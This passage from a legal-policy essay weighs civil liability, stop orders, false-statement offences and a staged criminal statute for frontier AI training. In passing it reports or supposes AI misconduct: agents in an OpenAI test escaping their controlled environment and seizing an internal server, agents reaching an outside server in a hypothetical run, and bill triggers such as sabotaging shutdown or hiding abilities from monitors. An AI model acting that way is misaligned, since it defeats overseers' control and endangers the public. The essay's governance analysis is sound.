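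Some legal scholars would rely on compensation instead. American courts impose strict civil liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which remain risky even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. In a negligence case over a car crash, he explains, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that takes all the standard precautions might therefore owe nothing, even though nobody knows whether they work. Renee Henson made a similar proposal in the *Temple Law Review* in 2024.

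Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because a company that has killed a million people will go bankrupt long before it has paid the damages for their deaths. He proposes punitive damages after *near misses*, smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophic. If a company can pay at most $10 billion, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could in principle make developers pay in advance for $10 trillion of harm. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion.

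Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is a better basis than strict liability for most claims. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and an activity may stop counting as abnormally dangerous once it is common. He also doubts that a court could clearly distinguish the ability to find flaws in simple code from the ability to attack a power grid. Under strict liability, developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit, so they might withhold useful abilities, such as medical diagnosis.

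All of these proposals concern civil liability, and none is an argument for prison. Blasting is legal, and a careful company that damages a neighbour's house must pay for the damage even though it did nothing wrong. If frontier training is abnormally dangerous in the same sense, the comparison implies that the law should make developers pay for the harm, not treat them as criminals.

Supporters of a criminal offence can still reply that a prison sentence would fall on the managers themselves, but so would a civil fine on individual managers or a ban on running an AI company. Criminologists also generally find that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence.

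Harsh penalties can also make developers less willing to look for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that even civil liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks, which is one reason he wants regulation in advance. The threat of prison would probably make this worse, because a test result could become evidence against whoever ordered it. Under the US Constitution, individuals can also refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, so a regulator investigating an accident might lose its best witnesses. The fifth premise is therefore convincing only for managers who would knowingly break a safety rule because they could afford the fine. For honest mistakes, civil penalties and inspections are likely to do more good.

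### Regulating use, innovation and foreign competition

Many people in the AI industry would regulate how customers use models but not how developers build them. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued in June 2024 that liability should arise from products designed for particular customers, not from the underlying models. This approach makes sense when a bank uses a model to reject loans unfairly, but it does not help if someone steals the model before it has any customers.

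Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that rules on use would miss some of the most serious risks, and add that such rules can burden developers as much as rules on models do. But they object to rules triggered by the compute used to train a model. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. Future models may also keep learning after release, in which case their training would never end. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. A criminal court could then tell from a company's accounts whether the law applied, though the prosecutor would still have to prove what the company had done wrong.

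ITIF, a technology think tank, opposes the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, arguing that AI already brings clear benefits, that many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that a ban would give China a lead without removing the danger. These are serious objections to banning powerful models, but they have much less force against making it a crime to leave a model unprotected. Securing a model costs far less than giving it up, and a foreign government that steals an American model gets its abilities almost for free.

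Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws, a risk that Weil acknowledges for strict civil liability. The risk is worse for a training offence than for a release offence, because countries, like American states, will struggle to punish training that happens outside their borders. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's civil judgments. A training offence would require governments to agree on the basic security rules and on extradition, which would be much harder.

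### Training as protected speech

Developers could also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects training as a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Developers might say that selecting texts and training a model on them is also expression.

Even if a court agreed, the government could probably still regulate what the model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not any ideas it expressed. A duty to secure a model's weights also targets function, and it doesn't restrict what the developer can say. A ban on publishing weights comes closer to restricting speech, so this objection is a poor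 reason to prefer liability at release.

### What survives

The first three premises make a strong case for regulating training from the first day. None of them depends on anyone having done wrong, so they support inspections and security rules more directly than they support prison.

The argument does not justify a general crime of training a dangerous model. In the example run, such a crime would punish managers for an ability they had not foreseen on day 0.

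The case for punishment is much stronger from day 60. A manager who reads the hacking result, knows that the weights lack the protection the law requires, and lets the run continue knowingly exposes other people to serious danger. The wrong does not depend on a forecast or on a later decision to release the model. A legislature could fairly make this a crime if it had told developers beforehand what protection they needed and gave a defence to managers who promptly stopped the run and secured the weights.

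A manager who knowingly starts the run without that protection is a harder case, because at first there is nothing worth stealing. On Duff and Marshall's account, the state could still punish the manager, but only for breaking a justified rule.

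## Offences that need no forecast: broken duties, defied orders and false statements

A company can break a safety rule before anyone knows what its model will be able to do. It can also defy an official order to stop, or lie to a regulator about its safeguards. A prosecutor can prove any of these without showing that the model would have been dangerous. Laws on medicines, workplaces and car emissions already punish such conduct. Bills before Congress would apply similar rules to AI, mostly with civil penalties.

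### Medicines made the wrong way

Under section 351(a)(2)(B) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker did not follow current good manufacturing practice, which includes rules on cleaning equipment, keeping records and investigating failed tests. This is true even if every tablet in the batch is perfect. Congress added the rule in 1962 because testing a few tablets proves little about the rest of the batch, and a factory cannot test them all when testing usually destroys them. A clean test result similarly does not prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. A legislature could therefore treat a model as unlawfully made if its developer trained it without the required security, whatever the model turned out to do.

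The basic offence carries up to a year in prison and requires no fault. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a supermarket chain's food warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, the chain's president, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, even though he had left the cleaning to others. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to do either. The rule is harsh, but courts have kept sentences low. Park paid a $250 fine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), two egg producers whose contaminated eggs had made many people ill each received three months in prison.

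Under drug law, the crime usually occurs late, when a company ships an adulterated drug or holds it for sale. A factory that finds a bad batch and destroys it has normally committed no crime. This works for medicines because a bad batch harms nobody while it stays in the factory. But a thief can copy an AI checkpoint months before release, so an equivalent offence for AI would have to apply from the start of training.

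Such a duty would delay some training runs, but at least one leading developer has accepted this kind of delay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January, partly to improve the security of its weights.

### Exposing people to risk at work

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Science Museum case established that a possibility of danger counts as a risk.

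In *R v Chargot* (2008), a worker had died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned. The House of Lords held that the prosecution did not have to identify exactly what the defendants had done wrong. Once the prosecution proves that an employer exposed someone to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Lord Hope added that the Act is concerned with real risks, not trivial or fanciful ones.

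This kind of offence needs some evidence of danger. On day 0 of the example run, the company could answer that nearly random weights create no real risk. By day 60, the prosecution could show that a thief might use the checkpoint against a hospital, without estimating how likely that was. The company would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have protected the weights better, which would be hard when its own protocol required better protection. The drug rule is therefore more useful at the start of a run, and the British rule becomes useful once the weights are worth stealing.

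Shifting the burden of proof to the defendant is harder to justify when managers face prison. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted the shift partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. Parliament has since introduced a sentence of up to two years. An AI statute could reasonably put the burden on a company that faces a fine, but the prosecution should have to prove every element against a manager who faces prison.

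### Orders to stop

British inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice, which orders an employer to stop an activity that the inspector believes risks serious injury. Ignoring the notice is a crime. S. 5616, the lapsed Romney bill, would have used a similar order to block a release. Four later American proposals, none of which is law, would give the government power to stop a model from being used, released or trained.

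| Proposal (2026) | Who decides | What they must find | Could they stop training? | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has already happened | Not expressly | Civil, up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Civil, up to $10 million a day; criminal, up to 10 years if wilful |
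| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Apparently not | Contempt of court, which can be civil or criminal |
| Amodei's proposal, November | The government | An unacceptable risk to the public | Yes | None specified |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The Secretary could not order a company to act until a "covered incident" had occurred, such as when a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides an ability from a monitor, or causes ten deaths through conduct nobody intended. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as still in committee.

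Representative Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, cited the OpenAI break-in as a reason to pass the bill, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill might not have applied to that incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test. A prosecutor could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a *controlled* environment, and that the agents had left that environment. But the bill also covers only companies that offer the system to outsiders, and OpenAI never offered the research model. For the same reason, the Secretary could not use the power in the example run until the release on day 180.

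The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from help with a weapon, from a cyberattack or similar crime that the model carries out largely unsupervised, or from the model evading control.

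An order could begin as a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would have ten days to request a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Orders would also cover fine-tuned or merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. A company therefore could not avoid an order by retraining the model for a week and renaming it, as it might have done under S. 5616.

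The FRONTIER Act's only criminal penalty applies to anyone who wilfully violates an order or wilfully directs someone else to do so. It could therefore apply to an executive who gave the instruction but did none of the technical work.

In the example run, the Secretary might not learn of the danger in time. At the rate of computation assumed earlier, the model passes the bill's size threshold on day 50, ten days before the hacking result. But the bill's incident-reporting rules cover events such as theft or loss of control, not alarming test scores. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally at least every three months. Internal use begins only on day 130, so the first summary to cover this model might arrive after the release. The company would probably have to report the day 140 escape within 72 hours of learning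 of it. If the Secretary then served a provisional order on day 145, it could last until day 190. A manager who knowingly defied that order by releasing the model on day 180 would face up to ten years in prison.

Anthropic's position changed over the year. In June, the company asked in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* for government power to block or deter the *deployment* of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework's penalties would be civil and would depend on a company's global revenue. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), registered evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the Commerce Department could then ask a judge to suspend the model's release or use. The bill's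 thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion match those in the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model's development. If that account is right, the bill would bar them from halting a training run without giving the Commerce Department that power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

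On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further by proposing a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, and government power to block internal training as well as releases. Stanton reports that he wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei would also block training above set levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. He still opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

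### Who makes the forecast

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Commerce would still have to make a forecast, though the evidence for it could be weaker than a jury would require. At a hearing, the Secretary would need only "adequate evidence", and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

This is defensible because the crime is defying the order. A manager who thinks the Secretary is wrong can obey and appeal. A provisional order causes a delay of about six weeks, roughly as long as the one Anthropic chose for its own next model.

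The justification for punishing defiance of an order fails if there is no real appeal. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot rely on an administrative order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to have a court review it. The FRONTIER Act forbids courts to review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If a provisional order lapsed without becoming final, a manager who had defied it would have a strong defence. Limiting the crime to final orders would solve this, but a company could then publish its weights during the first few weeks without being prosecuted. Letting a judge review provisional orders within days would be better.

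### Lying to a regulator

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in most cases. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 set only civil penalties for false safety reports, but section 1001 would also apply to reports that developers send to the Commerce Department.

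Prosecutors have used such laws without having to prove that a product hurt anyone. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. In 2017 a court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped to mislead American regulators about the software, to seven years in prison.

Suppose the law required the company in the example run to tell a regulator on day 0 whether it had the security its protocol required. A manager who answered yes, knowing the answer was no, would commit the crime by submitting the form. The prosecutor would need the form, an inspection of the computers and proof of what the manager knew. The same would be true of a manager who sent the regulator a false score for the day 60 test.

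A false statement about a fact is much easier to prove than a false opinion. A manager who writes that a model is "safe" may believe it, and experts may disagree about whether it is. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, because the questioner should have asked a clearer question. A regulator should therefore ask specific questions, such as who can copy the weights, which tests the company ran and what the scores were. The FRONTIER Act's ban on knowingly conveying "a false impression" is broader than perjury, which is acceptable for a civil penalty but risky for a crime.

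These offences also depend on a duty to test and report. A company that runs no tests has no results to lie about, and withholding a bad result is usually a crime only if the law requires the company to disclose it.

### Paper compliance, vague rules, mistakes and capture

Critics of rule-based offences worry that companies will produce good paperwork but have bad security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the licensed private auditing in the Great American AI Act draft as "pseudo-independent". Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, although the payment could not depend on the result. A better inspection would test the safeguard itself, for example by hiring a team to try to copy the weights. A company that fakes its paperwork also exposes itself to a more serious charge. In 2013, the American subsidiary of the drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty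 to selling adulterated drugs and to lying to the government about its testing.

This answer is incomplete, because a company can follow every listed rule and still be careless in a way the regulator did not foresee. Civil law would have to cover that case, since punishing people for breaking unwritten rules would bring back the problem of fair notice.

Even written rules can be vague. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a judge deciding whether a drug company had followed good manufacturing practice complained that the regulations were broad and sometimes vague, and relied on experts to fill the gaps. That case was civil, and a criminal court should not have to fill gaps this way. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that whether anyone can enforce OpenAI's proposed federal framework will depend on its undefined terms. A legislature can solve this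 by criminalizing only breaches of specific rules, such as a ban on connecting a hacking test to the internet, and leaving duties to be "reasonable" to civil law. A regulator can write and update those rules. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to punish breaches of an agency's regulations as crimes.

Regulators also make mistakes, and a mistaken order can do serious harm. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order covered some of Anthropic's employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to The Next Web. Whether or not the danger justified it, the order affected far more people than those it was aimed at. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary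 restrict particular users or uses instead, and would require the Secretary to lift an order once the risk had passed.

An appeal can correct a mistaken safety order. An inspector ordered Chevron to keep workers off corroded stairways on a North Sea platform, but later tests showed that the metal was strong enough. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal could use those tests to cancel the order. An AI statute should also let companies appeal using later evidence, but require them to obey the order in the meantime.

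Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. They can afford compliance staff that a new competitor cannot, and they employ many of the people a regulator would consult. Anthropic's draft shows the danger, since it proposed limits on a power that the government might need to use to stop Anthropic. Applying the rules only to very large training runs would spare small companies. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself instead of relying on a new industry of private assessors. But without enough skilled staff, it would depend on the companies' own judgement.

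### An illustrative staged statute

The following statute is an illustration that no legislature has proposed. It would apply to training runs above a set size. Before it took effect, a regulator would publish a list of required safeguards, covering who may copy the weights, which networks a test may use and when the company must test the model.

| Stage | Prohibited act | What a manager must have known | Maximum sentence |
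|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting or continuing a run without a listed safeguard | That the safeguard was missing, or probably was | 1 year |
| 2 | Continuing to train, test or use the model after a warning result without taking the required steps, or in breach of an order | The result or the order, and the failure to comply | 5 years |
| 3 | Releasing a model that creates a serious risk of mass casualties or comparable damage | The risk, even if the manager hoped that no harm would follow | 10 years |

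A *warning result* would be a test score above a published threshold, or agents escaping the network they are allowed to use. After a high score, the company would have two days to stop or to put every listed safeguard in place. After an escape, it would have to stop the activity at once and could resume only after someone outside the team had checked the repairs. It would have to report both kinds of result to the regulator. Much of this would turn existing promises into law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes developers' policies that already provide for tests during training and set conditions for halting development.

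The next table applies the statute to the example run and compares managers who never fix the missing security with managers who fix it on day 61. The assumptions are that the missing security is on the list, that the day 60 score is above the mark, and that both sets of managers know these facts at the time.

| Day | If the managers never fix the security | If they fix it on day 61 |
|---|---|---|
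| 0: run starts | Stage 1 offence begins | Stage 1 offence begins |
| 60: hacking result | Stage 2 offence begins two days later | Stage 1 offence ends on day 61 |
| 100: main run ends, post-training follows | Stage 2 offence continues, because post-training is training | No new offence |
| 130: internal use begins | Stage 2 offence continues, because it covers use | No new offence |
| 140: agents reach an outside server | Another stage 2 offence if they carry on without a check | Stage 2 offence only if they carry on without a check |
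| 180: public release | Stage 3 offence if they knew of a serious risk | Stage 3 offence if they knew of a serious risk |

The managers who fix the security on day 61 have still committed the minor offence, but a court should sentence them leniently because there was little worth stealing for most of that time. They would face a much longer sentence from day 62, which gives them a strong reason to act when the result arrives.

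The escape on day 140 is not a crime in itself. If the network met the listed rules and the agents found an unknown flaw, nobody would be guilty unless the managers carried on without an outside check. Under this statute, OpenAI managers who knew in July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal server would have committed the stage 2 offence by resuming the tests without such a check, even if it would have missed the flaw the agents used next.

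The release on day 180 is the only event that would require the jury to assess the model's danger. Even though the finished model could be tested, the jury would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was serious. If an official had already prohibited the release, the prosecutor could avoid that question by charging the stage 2 offence and accepting its shorter maximum sentence.
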